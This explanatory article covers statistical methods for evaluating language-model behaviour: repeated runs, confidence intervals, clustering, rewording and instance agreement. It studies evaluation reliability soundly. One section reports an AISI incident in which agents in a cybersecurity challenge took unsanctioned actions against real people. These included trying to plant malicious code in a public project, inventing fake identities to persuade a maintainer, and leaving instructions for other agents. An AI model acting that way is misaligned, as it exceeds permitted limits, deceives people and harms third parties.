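These intervals are for the true rate. A retest result can fall further away, because the retest has its own sampling error. If the true rate stays at 70%, two tests of 100 runs will differ by no more than about 13 points in 95% of cases. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, recommend reporting this wider range, called a prediction interval. They tested six models, all now old, on two sets of questions about compass directions, repeating each set up to 30 times. With temperature 0 and a fixed seed, three repeats were usually enough for a prediction interval no more than one percentage point wide. That finding applies to questions with right answers, where the aim is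 a stable total score. With the folder prompt, temperature 0 and a fixed seed could hide the deletions altogether.

To work out how many runs are needed to detect a change, the tester uses a different calculation, called a power analysis. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the asking rate from 70% to 40%, the tester needs about 40 runs before the change and 40 after it. Detecting a fall from 70% to 60% with the same chance takes about 350 runs before and 350 after.

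Wadi and Fredette (2025), in *A Monte-Carlo Sampling Framework For Reliable Evaluation of Large Language Models*, also choose the number of runs by power analysis. They asked 16 models how much they would pay for each of six products, such as coffee pods, and collected 100 responses per product in each of three conditions. In two conditions, the prompt first mentioned an irrelevant high or low number. In the third, which had no such number, the standard deviation of a model's prices ranged from almost nothing to 44% of the average price.

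Wadi and Fredette take this as evidence that a single response is inadequate for most models, but the highest figure is for one small model, Llama 3.2 11B, pricing paper towels. GPT-4.1's prices varied by 6 to 12%, and Llama 4 Scout's hardly varied at all for four of the six products. The average of five prices that vary by 10% is about as precise as the average of 100 prices that vary by 44%, so a short pilot to measure the variation can save many runs.

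The tester should fix the number of runs before the main test begins. If a tester repeats the folder prompt until the first deletion and then reports the share of runs that ended in a deletion, the reported rate will average about 52% for a model whose true deletion rate is 30%.

### Measures of spread

When replies fall into several categories, the rate of asking leaves out how the other replies are distributed. Evaluators use four other measures to describe the spread:

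- The modal-response share is the proportion of runs that give the most common response.
- The flip rate is 1 minus the modal-response share. Some researchers use the same name for the chance that two runs differ, so a report should define it.
- Pairwise agreement is the probability that two runs give the same response, which is the sum of the squared probabilities of the categories.
- Entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of category i. It is 0 bits if the model always responds in the same way and 1 bit if it is evenly split between two responses.

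The table compares the folder model with another that asks equally often but divides its other runs evenly between deleting, archiving and refusing.

| Measure | Asks 70%, deletes 30% | Asks 70%, three others 10% each |
|---|---|---|
| Modal-response share | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Flip rate | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Pairwise agreement | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Entropy | 0.88 bits | 1.36 bits |

The modal-response share is useful if the company plans to run the model several times and act on the most common response. The flip rate is the chance that a single run differs from the model's usual behaviour, so it suits someone judging a benchmark that runs each prompt once. Pairwise agreement measures how often two employees who type the same words will get the same treatment. Entropy is the most sensitive of the four to rare extra categories, so it is useful for finding prompts with unexpected responses, though few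 readers will know what 0.88 bits means in practice. None of these measures shows which response is most common. A model that always deletes gets a perfect score on all four, so the tester should always report the response rates as well.

Some evaluators count a model as consistent only if every run agrees. For the folder prompt, the probability that all runs agree is 0.58 with two runs and 0.17 (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵) with five, even though the model is the same. Readers therefore need to know the number of runs to interpret a result of this kind.

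Small samples also distort most of these measures. With ten runs, the folder model's measured entropy averages 0.80 bits instead of 0.88, and the modal-response share of a model evenly split between two responses averages 62% instead of 50%. Counting the pairs of runs that match corrects this for pairwise agreement. If seven of ten runs ask and three delete, 24 of the 45 pairs match, or 53%. Over many such tests, this method averages the correct 58%, whereas summing the squares of the observed shares averages about 62%.

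This distortion affects how to read *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), in which models answered questions about patients whose habits may have contributed to their illness. The models rated, for example, how responsible a patient was for smoking, or for being refused a kidney. The study covered 12 models, seven of them run both with and without reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. Each configuration was run in ten separate sessions at temperature 1. The median modal-response share across configurations ranged from 63% to 84%, depending on the question.

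Hosseini and colleagues compare these figures with chance levels of 20% for the five-point scale and 14% for the seven-point scale. Those levels are too low for ten runs, because the most common answer is identified only after the runs are finished. A model answering at random would have an average modal-response share of about 38% on the five-point scale and 32% on the seven-point scale. The models were still far above that. But if a model gives one answer on a seven-point scale with probability 0.63, two of its runs agree only 42 to 53% of the time, depending on how its other answers are spread.

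The lowest and highest figures, 63% and 84%, both come from questions about whether the patient was responsible for the behaviour itself. The 63% comes from the seven-point scale and scenarios that also varied what the patient knew about the risks. So the range may depend more on the scale and the scenarios than on how morally difficult the question is.

### Behaviour that is rare or never appears

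If the model deletes nothing in 50 runs, the tester can't conclude that it never will. A model with a true deletion rate of p has a (1 − p)⁵⁰ chance of deleting nothing in 50 runs. That chance falls to 5% when p is 5.8%, so a rate of about 6% is still consistent with the data at 95% confidence. A company whose staff give this kind of instruction 50 times a week could have about three deletions a week from a model that deleted nothing in the test.

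The rule of three gives the same limit without a calculator. If a behaviour does not occur in n runs, the upper 95% limit on its rate is about 3/n, as long as n is at least about 30. A tester needs about 300 runs without a deletion to claim that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to claim that it is below 0.1%. For 0 deletions in 50 runs, the rule gives a limit of 6%, but the Wilson interval goes up to 7.1% because it allows for error in both directions, so a report should state which limit it uses. A single deletion in 50 runs gives an estimate of 2% and a Wilson interval from 0.4% to 10.5%.

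A Bayesian analysis combines the data with an assumption about which rates were plausible beforehand. If the tester considered every rate equally likely, then after 50 runs without a deletion there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 5.7%. With that many runs and no deletions, the choice of method makes little difference unless the tester starts with strong expectations. *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) uses this approach to estimate how often models refuse harmful requests.

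A few runs without a failure cannot rule out a high failure rate. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Keita Broadwater gave four models, including GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 7B, about 225 safety prompts. With three runs per prompt at temperature 0, 81.7% of the combinations of prompt and model showed no failure, but three clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%. Broadwater then ran the same prompts 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. Many prompts with no failures in the short test now failed occasionally, and models with similar scores in that test had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two.

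Short tests give the correct failure rate on average, so Broadwater's conclusion that they systematically underestimate it isn't quite right. If a prompt fails in 10% of runs, three runs will show no failure 73% of the time, but in the remaining tests the observed rate will be 33% or more, and the average over many tests is still 10%. More runs increase the chance of seeing at least one failure. A short test across many prompts can therefore estimate a model's average failure rate well but identify unsafe prompts very poorly.

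Using fewer runs at higher temperatures is also questionable. Broadwater reasons that failures appear sooner when the output is more random, which helps if the aim is to find one. But 20 runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%, compared with 3% for 100 runs, so the upper limit on the failure rate is least strict at the temperature where failures are most likely.

### A hundred prompts

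A company that wants to know how often its model asks about unclear instructions in general needs to test many prompts. Suppose a tester has 100 ambiguous prompts, the model's average asking rate is 0.7, and the true rates for individual prompts have a variance of 0.09 (a standard deviation of 0.3). For a prompt with a true asking rate of p, the variance between runs is p(1 − p). The average of this variance over the prompts is the mean rate minus the squared mean minus the variance of the rates: 0.7 − 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.12.

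Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the standard error of the average from these two parts. If the tester runs each prompt K times and averages the results, the run-to-run part shrinks to 0.12/K, but the differences between prompts remain. Averaging over n prompts then divides both parts by n:

SE = √((0.09 + 0.12/K) / n)

| Runs per prompt | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
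| 1 | 100 | 0.046 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.039 |
| 5 | 500 | 0.034 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.030 |

However many runs the tester adds, the standard error never falls below √(0.09/100), or 0.030, because repeating these prompts provides no information about other prompts. Miller's advice is to stop adding runs once the run-to-run part is much smaller than the variance between prompts. (A thousand different prompts, run once each, would give a standard error of 0.014.)

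The tester has to calculate the standard error from the 100 prompt averages. Treating the 1,000 runs as independent would give 0.014 instead of 0.032, and the interval would be less than half as wide as it should be.

When a model answers in a single token without reasoning first, Miller suggests reading the token's probability directly, which removes the run-to-run variance. This would work for a forced choice between "A" and "B". It is less suitable for free text, where a question can begin in many ways and may follow thousands of tokens of reasoning.

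The lower limit of 0.030 applies only if the 100 prompts stand for a larger set. If the company cares only about these 100 prompts because they are the instructions its staff actually use, the 0.09 drops out of the formula, and the standard error is 0.035 with one run per prompt and 0.011 with ten. If the prompts do stand for a larger set, the formula assumes that they are a random sample of it. A tester who made up all 100 can't be sure that they resemble what office workers type.

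The differences between prompts also matter less in a retest. The tester can run the same 100 prompts before and after a software update and calculate the change for each prompt. If the true rates have stayed the same, the differences between prompts cancel out. With ten runs per prompt each time, the average change has a standard error of 0.015, compared with 0.045 if the tester ignores the pairing. If the update raised the rate on some prompts and lowered it on others, the standard error will be larger because the true change varies between prompts.

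Miller recommends the same paired calculation for comparing two models, since prompts that are hard for one model are often hard for the other. In one of the paper's examples, with 198 questions, the smallest difference that a tester would detect 80% of the time falls from 13.2 points with one run per question to 7.5 points with ten.

### Prompts that come in groups

Test writers often produce several prompts from one idea. If the 100 prompts are five variations on each of 20 scenarios, and the model tends to ask about all five or none, the test provides less information than 100 unrelated prompts would. Clustered standard errors correct for this. The tester subtracts the overall average from each prompt's score and adds up the differences within each scenario. Differences in opposite directions cancel, so the total is larger when the prompts in a scenario differ from the average in the same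 direction. The tester then squares each scenario's total, adds up the squares, divides by the square of the number of prompts, and takes the square root.

If the five scores within a scenario are unrelated, the standard error stays at about 0.032. If they correlate at 0.5, it rises to 0.055. If they are always identical, it is 0.071, the same as for 20 prompts. The method needs a fair number of scenarios, because an estimate based on only four or five is itself unreliable.

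The correction can be large. In Miller's analysis of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering by passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. The threefold increase on DROP comes from different questions about the same passage, although *evalci* (2026), a software library for these calculations, attributes it to repeated sampling of the same question. Runs of the same prompt also form a cluster, and clustering 1,000 runs by prompt gives essentially the same 0.032 as averaging them first. For tests with more than two models, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's methods with a single statistical model that treats questions and clusters as random samples.

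A conversation can also be a cluster. In the main experiment by Hosseini and colleagues, a model worked through all the scenarios of one type in a single conversation, so earlier answers could influence later ones. When the researchers asked each question in a fresh conversation, average scores on the five-point scale changed by 0.44 points in a typical comparison. Anyone estimating how precise a model's average is should therefore treat each conversation as a cluster.

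Hosseini and colleagues base their main conclusions on one average per configuration, which is correct for a claim about language models in general. But for a claim about one model's response rate, ten answers from separate conversations count as ten observations, even if they are identical.

### Several actions in one agent run

An agent can take the same kind of action many times in a single run, so it is easy to count actions when the unit should be runs. If the folder model deletes eleven files in one run, that counts as one run with a deletion, not eleven.

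The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a more serious case in August 2026. It had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. The models had internet access, and the developers' misuse filters were off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, all in 10 of the runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to persuade a human maintainer to approve it.

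| Model | Runs | Unsanctioned actions | Runs with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 17 | 9 (21%) |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2 | 1 (3%) |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 19 | 10 (8%) |

Dividing 19 actions by 122 runs gives 16%, but this is the average number of actions per run, not the probability that a run contains one. An agent that took three such actions in every run would score 300%. The actions within a run also depend on one another. An agent that has created a fake identity is likely to use it to send a message, and whether an investigator counts that as one action or two is partly a matter of judgement. AISI describes the 19 as a few connected behaviours, mostly from a single sustained line of activity by one agent, so treating them as 19 independent events would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. The number of actions is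 still worth reporting as a measure of how far an agent went once it had started.

For Mythos 5, the Wilson interval around 9 of 43 runs is 11 to 35%. Even that is probably too narrow, because the runs weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. If some of the nine runs went wrong only because of what an earlier agent had left behind, the tester should treat them and that earlier run as one cluster.

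The 8% for all runs combined depends on how many runs each model had, so it is not the rate of any particular model. Some runs also had a faulty prompt that made the challenge appear unsolvable to the agent unless it went beyond the intended task. To measure a response rate, a tester would need to report results for the faulty and correct prompts separately for each model and, before each new run, remove everything earlier agents had left online.

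## Testing whether answers survive rewording

Even thousands of runs of the folder prompt only show how the model responds to one wording, and office workers will phrase the same request in their own ways. Psychologists address this problem with parallel forms, differently worded versions of a test item meant to measure the same thing. A tester can do the same with a prompt, but the versions have to be equivalent, and each needs enough runs to separate the effect of wording from chance.

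### Running a parallel-forms test

Each rewording has to keep the facts and the choice the same. For the folder prompt, "delete the old reports" would rule out archiving them, and "clean up last year's reports" would settle what "old" means. Adding "I'm in a hurry" would give the model a reason not to ask. If the model asks more or less often after any of these changes, it may be responding sensibly to a different request.

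Small differences in meaning between wordings are easy to miss. *Value Leakage* (2026), a paper on how models' values affect their answers, uses four wordings of a question about how much a model likes an activity. One asks for a rating of "how much you would like me to do this activity", and another asks "How much would you personally enjoy this activity?" Someone could want a friend to see a dentist without enjoying dental visits themselves, so a model could give the two questions different ratings without being inconsistent.

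The people who check that the original prompt is ambiguous can also check the reworded versions, with each person reading only one version. If readers of different versions disagree about what the request means more than readers of the same version do, the versions are not equivalent.

Another check is to have the same people answer both versions. Jung, Lutz and colleagues did this in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), with 150 people in the US and three questionnaires, on sexism, racism and morality. They used the people's consistency as the standard for 17 models, because even a careful rewording can shift the meaning slightly. Most models fell within the human range. The test was lenient, though, since a model failed only if it was less consistent than almost all the people.

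The tester then runs every version many times, each time in a fresh instance. Suppose 100 runs of each version give these results:

| Wording | Runs in which the model asks |
|---|---|
| "Clean up the old reports in the shared folder" | 70 |
| "Clean up the shared folder's old reports" | 45 |
| "In the shared folder, clean up the old reports" | 66 |
| "Can you clean up the old reports in the shared folder?" | 73 |
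| "The old reports in the shared folder need cleaning up" | 61 |

The average rate is 63%, and the five rates have a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. Sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of about 5 points. Subtracting the sampling variance leaves a standard deviation of about 10 points due to the wording. With only ten runs per version, sampling alone would produce about 15 points, which could easily hide an effect of this size.

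Many researchers run each version once and count how often the answer flips. That count needs a baseline too. One run of the first wording and one run of the second would disagree 52% of the time, but two runs of the first wording already disagree 42% of the time. The asking rate fell by 25 points between the two wordings, while the flip rate rose only 10 points above this baseline.

### When the model picks a position

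When a prompt forces a choice between two options, a model that always picks the first one gives the same answer every time until the tester swaps their order. The table compares such a model with two others on a choice between asking about the reports and deleting them.

| Model | Asks when "ask" is first | Asks when "ask" is second | Average | Two runs agree, "ask" first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
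| Always picks the first option | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Leans towards the first option | 90% | 50% | 70% | 82% |
| Ignores the order | 70% | 70% | 70% | 58% |

A tester who always listed "ask" first would rate the first model as the most consistent of the three, although its answer has nothing to do with the reports. Running half of the tests in each order, as Scherrer and colleagues did, reveals the problem. The tester should report the rate for each order as well as the average, because the average cannot distinguish the second model from the third. Asking for free-text replies removes the tester's list of options, but the user's message may still contain one, as in "should I archive these or delete them?"

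Jung and colleagues found large effects of this kind in real models. They reversed the order of the answer options in each questionnaire, so that a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" began with "strongly agree". Only 19% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers on the sexism questionnaire stayed the same, as did 28% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers on the racism questionnaire. Both are small models, but most of the larger ones also fell well short of full consistency.

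Jung and colleagues expected nearly all answers to stay the same, because reversing a scale has little effect on people. Some answers would have changed by chance, since the models ran at their default temperatures. But for most models, at least 75% of answers stayed the same when a question mark replaced the colon at the end of the prompt, so chance is unlikely to explain why as few as 19% stayed the same when the scale was reversed. The reversal test can also miss a model that ignores the question, because a model that always picks the middle of five options will never change its answer.

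### Moral dilemmas told in different ways

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports a much larger test, using 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 11 altered versions of each post. The paper gives the total as nearly 30,000, but the number of judgments implies about 32,000. Four models, now about two generations old, judged each version once at temperature 0.4. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or say that they needed more information.

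Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as the weather. Point-of-view edits retold the story in the first or third person without references to the forum. Persuasion edits added a remark such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". These are not parallel forms, because other people's opinions can be evidence about who was at fault.

Two people checked 100 of the altered versions, and both thought that all 100 preserved the central conflict. One noted unintended changes in 19 versions and the other in 8, but their agreement rate implies that only one version was on both lists. This is good evidence that the edits preserved the central conflict, but weaker evidence that they changed nothing else.

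Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had each model judge the original posts three times to measure ordinary variation. They counted a flip when an altered version of a post received a verdict that differed from the model's most common one for the original.

| Model | Originals without three identical verdicts | Flips, surface | Flips, point of view | Flips, persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
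| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the surface edits, which flip 7.5% of verdicts on average, mostly stay within the models' own noise of 4 to 13%. But GPT-4.1's flip rate is almost twice its own noise figure. The noise figure is also too high a baseline, because three runs give three chances for an odd verdict to appear, while an altered version has only one chance to differ from the usual verdict. If only two verdicts are in play, sampling alone would flip verdicts at one third to two thirds of the rate in the first column. By that standard, surface edits had a small effect of their own on every model except perhaps DeepSeek V3.

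The larger effect of point of view is harder to interpret. The original posts were already in the first person, so the first-person versions often changed little more than the forum's jargon, such as "AITA" to "Am I at fault". They still flipped 21.3% of verdicts, against 27.3% for the third-person versions. The models also received different instructions and different names for the verdicts with these versions. Much of the effect may therefore come from the change of task, and the move from first to third person seems to add only about six percentage points.

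Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed the instructions while keeping the posts the same. When they asked for an explanation before the verdict, 22.8% of verdicts flipped. When they moved the instructions to the system prompt, 22.5% flipped. They conclude that the way of asking had a larger effect than anything else they varied. However, these figures come from a sample of 100 posts, 25 for each of four verdicts. The most stable verdict, that the other party was at fault, made up 55.6% of verdicts in the full set, so the sample has a larger share of unstable posts and would probably show more flips under any change.

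Removing the instructions flipped 55.0% of verdicts. Without them, the models replied in free text, and another model sorted the replies into the five verdicts. That model agreed with one human rater on only 47.5% of a validation sample and with a second on only 55.9%, so some of these flips are probably sorting errors.

### Do the prompts that vary most also flip most?

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran 200 of the original posts 15 times each and calculated the entropy of the verdicts, scaled from 0 (always the same verdict) to 1 (all five equally common). Entropy averaged 0.043 for GPT-4.1 and 0.157 for DeepSeek V3. Altered versions flipped the verdict most often on posts whose verdicts also varied across repeats.

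The abstract gives correlations of 0.37 to 0.71 between entropy and flips, but a more careful calculation in the text gives 0.23 to 0.49. That calculation uses runs 2 to 15 for entropy and counts flips relative to run 1. Including run 1 in the entropy would have inflated the correlation, because an unusual verdict in that run would have raised both the entropy and the number of flips.

Even the lower correlations don't show that rewording has more effect on posts with varied verdicts, because sampling could explain most of the flips on those posts. At an entropy of 0.4, which corresponds to a 65/35 split between two verdicts, the estimated flip rate was 35 to 55%, but two runs of exactly the same text would disagree about 46% of the time. At an entropy of 0.05, two runs of the same text would disagree about 3% of the time, yet the estimated flip rate was 15 to 25%, so the effect of the edits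 is clearer on posts with settled verdicts.

There is still good reason to expect rewording to change the answer more easily in close calls, because the same change in a token's score shifts an even choice more than a lopsided one. If new wording lowers the score for asking by 0.5 at temperature 1, an asking rate of 50% falls to 38%, but a rate of 98% falls only to 97%. To test this properly, the researchers would need to run each altered version repeatedly and compare rates instead of single verdicts.

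High entropy is nevertheless a useful warning. If a model's response to a prompt varies across 15 repeats, a single run of a reworded version will tell the tester very little. Posts on which the models initially blamed everyone or no one were the least stable. (The published flip rates for the separate verdicts, from 8.9% to 54.0%, are too high to fit the overall rate of 12.4%, so only their order is informative.)

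### Personality scores that change with question order

*Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reports a test of how stable models' personality scores are. The abstract counts 25 models with published weights, while the methods list 29 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. The models answered a 44-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits and a 27-item one on manipulation, narcissism and psychopathy. The temperature was 0 except in the reasoning tests. The researchers tested 250 random question orders and, separately, 100 paraphrases of each question.

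Reordering the questions alone changed the answers. For a typical question, even models with more than 400 billion parameters had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. A model that answers 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3. Tosato and colleagues warn that answers two or three standard deviations from the mean could appear as sudden shifts in behaviour, but three standard deviations of 0.3 are less than one step on the scale. However, answers to some questions could still vary much more than the average.

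Question order could affect the answers only because each model answered the questions in one conversation, with its earlier answers still in the context. Reordering therefore tests how earlier answers influence later ones, and using a fresh instance for each question would remove the effect. Temperature 0 may also exaggerate the variation, since a new order can then change the model's answer when two answers are nearly tied.

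Larger models were more consistent when the questions changed order. Paraphrasing added variation beyond that from reordering in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, but the difference was not significant in the 19 smaller models. Rewriting the items to suit a language model (for example, changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects") made no clear difference to how much the answers varied.

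A Buddhist monk persona made the model's answers less variable, and a persona based on schizophrenia made them more variable. The abstract reports higher variability for "misaligned personas" in general, but the text reports it for only one of the two clinical personas in the main results, the schizophrenia one.

With paraphrased questions, keeping earlier answers in the conversation history made models above 50 billion parameters more consistent but smaller models much less consistent.

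In tests at temperature 0.6, reasoning also tended to increase the variation between runs. Yet with reasoning, most of the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models assigned a higher probability to the answer they gave. Both can happen because a model that has reasoned its way to 4 is almost certain to output the token "4", but it may reason its way to 3 in another run. A tester who relies on the probability of the final token could therefore mistake a variable answer for a stable one.

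### Do models have stable dispositions?

Tosato and colleagues suggest that models may lack "a stable behavioral core", possibly because training on many people's writing lets them simulate many personalities at once. They say people, by contrast, have fairly stable views of themselves. But they did not retest any people under the same conditions, and the HEXACO retest showed that people's answers to single questionnaire items also change.

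Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024) describes a study in which Jared Moore and colleagues asked models 8,000 questions on 300 topics, with paraphrases, related questions and translations. Large models such as GPT-4 were fairly consistent, sometimes more so than people. They were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving. Moore concluded that we should not attribute values to models on controversial topics, although he also thought a range of answers could be desirable on those topics.

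The strongest recent evidence for stable preferences comes from Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, a UK AI Security Institute study. They asked five unnamed frontier models to choose between every pair of 72 donation recipients, and ranked the recipients from these choices using Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. They also asked each model to rank 36 of the recipients directly. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 in every model. Rankings by preference were unrelated to rankings by name, so the models were not simply following alphabetical order.

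The rankings also predicted what the models did in separate conversations. When a user asked which of two recipients to support, the models' advice correlated with their preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. The models also refused more often to give donation advice when they ranked the recipients low. None of these prompts told the models to act on their preferences.

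Still, "which do you prefer?" and "which should I donate to?" are nearly parallel forms, so the very high correlations may show consistency across rewordings more than across different kinds of behaviour. Slama and colleagues found much weaker effects when they told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a recipient. Two models were more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear relationship. The differences were under one percentage point. They detected no effect on longer tasks with tools, although the test was too small to rule out a modest one.

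Other results also suggest that preferences carry over to some behaviour but not all. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings to the choices of seven models. The rankings predicted further choices with 94.4% average accuracy, but the preferences did not work as incentives. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in dedicated preference tests than in strategic games. In *Value Leakage*, however, how long models persisted in a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive the donation.

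### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

The method of asking can also reverse a preference in a predictable direction. In the 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often chose a gamble with a likely small win over one with an unlikely large win, but demanded a higher price to sell the second gamble.

A recent experiment, still a work in progress, tested for the same pattern with 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. Each model chose between the two gambles in a pair in one conversation and priced each gamble in others, with ten samples of every question. The main comparison used 28 pairs.

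If c is the share of choices for the likely win, and v is the probability that the model prices it above the other gamble (with ties split evenly), then the chance that a choice and a pair of prices disagree is

c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v

For example, if the model chooses the likely win in 80% of runs but prices it higher in only 35%, the disagreement rate is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35, or 59%. Sampling alone can produce a high rate. If the model chooses the likely win in 70% of runs and prices it higher in 70%, the disagreement rate is still 42%.

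With the standard prompt, disagreement averaged 48.4% at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. At the highest settings, models chose the likely win but priced the other gamble higher 25.4% of the time, and did the opposite 5.3% of the time. Sampling noise would produce both directions equally often, so it cannot be the only cause. Disagreement was low in eight further pairs where one gamble was plainly better, so the models could compare gambles when they did not have to trade probability against payoff.

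More reasoning reduced disagreement here but increased variation in the personality tests. Mikaelson and colleagues suggested that models give stable answers to gambles because they calculate the average payoff, and this explanation may apply here too. Models have no similar calculation for how extraverted they are. The experiment can't confirm the explanation, because the reasoning settings also changed other things, including the length of most models' replies.

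### Which claims are compatible

Many of these results are compatible because the studies compared different things. Tosato and colleagues measured variation in answers to single questions. In the pairwise test by Slama and colleagues, each recipient appeared in 355 comparisons, so its rank could be very stable even if many individual choices were not.

Jung and colleagues found that questionnaire scores did not predict which models would behave in a more sexist or racist way. For instance, models with lower racism scores tended to show more racial bias when recommending neighbourhoods. This is consistent with the donation results, because Jung and colleagues compared different models, while Slama and colleagues compared recipients within each model. Each model's preferences can predict its advice even if questionnaire scores don't correctly rank different models by their behaviour.

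The gamble experiment is also compatible with the donation study. Both methods in the donation study had the model compare recipients directly, whereas choosing between gambles and pricing them may draw attention to different features. Probability may matter more in a choice, and the size of the win may matter more in a price. A model can be reliable within each method and still give opposite answers when the method changes, as people do.

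Models seem to have some stable dispositions, because the rankings of recipients agreed across methods and predicted advice in separate conversations. However, the preferences a model expresses also seem to depend on which reasonable question it is asked, since choosing and pricing often disagreed in the same direction.

For the folder prompt, a tester can check a supposed disposition by predicting new results. The five wordings gave an average asking rate of 63%, with a standard deviation between wordings of about 10 points. If a sixth wording gives 58%, the average was a useful guide. If it gives 15%, the tester should check whether people read the new wording differently. If they don't, the company cannot rely on the 63% figure for whatever its staff type.

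## Agreement between instances of the same model

Each employee who types the folder instruction opens a separate instance, so a large company may have hundreds of instances of one model running at once, all on the same weights. If the prompt, the rest of the context and the settings are also the same, every instance is equally likely to ask a question, but their responses may still differ.

Each instance makes its own random draws, so even if a colleague's instance has just deleted eleven files, the chance that a new instance will ask is still 70%. Statisticians call such runs independent given the prompt. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* that caching or changes on the provider's servers during a test would break this independence.

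### Why instances agree across many prompts

Across a set of prompts, the answers of two instances are correlated because both have the same response rate on each prompt and that rate differs between prompts. In the earlier set of 100 ambiguous prompts, the asking rate had a mean of 0.7 and a variance of 0.09 between prompts. If one instance asks about a randomly chosen prompt, the model probably asks often on that prompt, and the chance that a second instance also asks is 83%. If the first instance does not ask, the chance is 40%.

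On a prompt with asking rate p, two instances agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p(1 − p)

The average of p(1 − p) over the 100 prompts is 0.12, so two instances agree on 76% of prompts. If they asked questions at the same overall rate but regardless of the prompt, they would agree on 58% (0.7² + 0.3²). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is therefore (0.76 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.43.

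The intraclass correlation across prompts has the same value. The variance between prompts is 0.09 and the average variance between runs is 0.12, so the ICC is 0.09 / 0.21, or 0.43. To see why they match, write μ for the average rate and σ² for the variance between prompts. Observed agreement exceeds chance agreement by 2σ², and perfect agreement would exceed it by 2μ(1 − μ). A yes-or-no answer has a total variance of μ(1 − μ), so

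κ = 2σ² / 2μ(1 − μ) = σ² / μ(1 − μ) = ICC

*Beyond kappa* (Banerjee et al., 1999) explains that this version of kappa assumes both raters have the same underlying rate. This holds for two instances with the same weights and context, so any gap between their overall rates is sampling error. It may not hold for two human coders, who can have different habits. With a single prompt, σ² (the variance between prompts) is zero, so the expected kappa is also zero.

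Kappa also depends on which prompts the tester includes. If the tester adds 100 clear prompts on which the model never asks for clarification, kappa rises from 0.43 to 0.74, even though the model's behaviour on the ambiguous prompts has not changed.

Results from real tests vary widely for similar reasons. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems, and the ICC ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. About 80% of the time, a model either passed a problem in all five runs or failed it in all five, though the low temperature they used (0.3) would have made runs more alike. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, the share of variance due to the scenario ranged from near zero to 31%. We can infer little about ambiguous prompts from either result.

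In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) advise that when developers replace a component of an agent with a more accurate one, they should trust the improvement only if the ICC also rises. Developers who follow this rule could reject a clear improvement. Suppose the old component succeeds in 95% of runs on half the queries and in 5% on the rest, while the new one succeeds in 95% of runs on all of them. Accuracy rises from 50% to 95% and the variance between runs of the same query is unchanged, but the ICC falls from 0.81 to zero because the queries no longer differ. Mustahsan and colleagues also recommend reporting the variance within queries, which in this example would show that the runs had not become less consistent.

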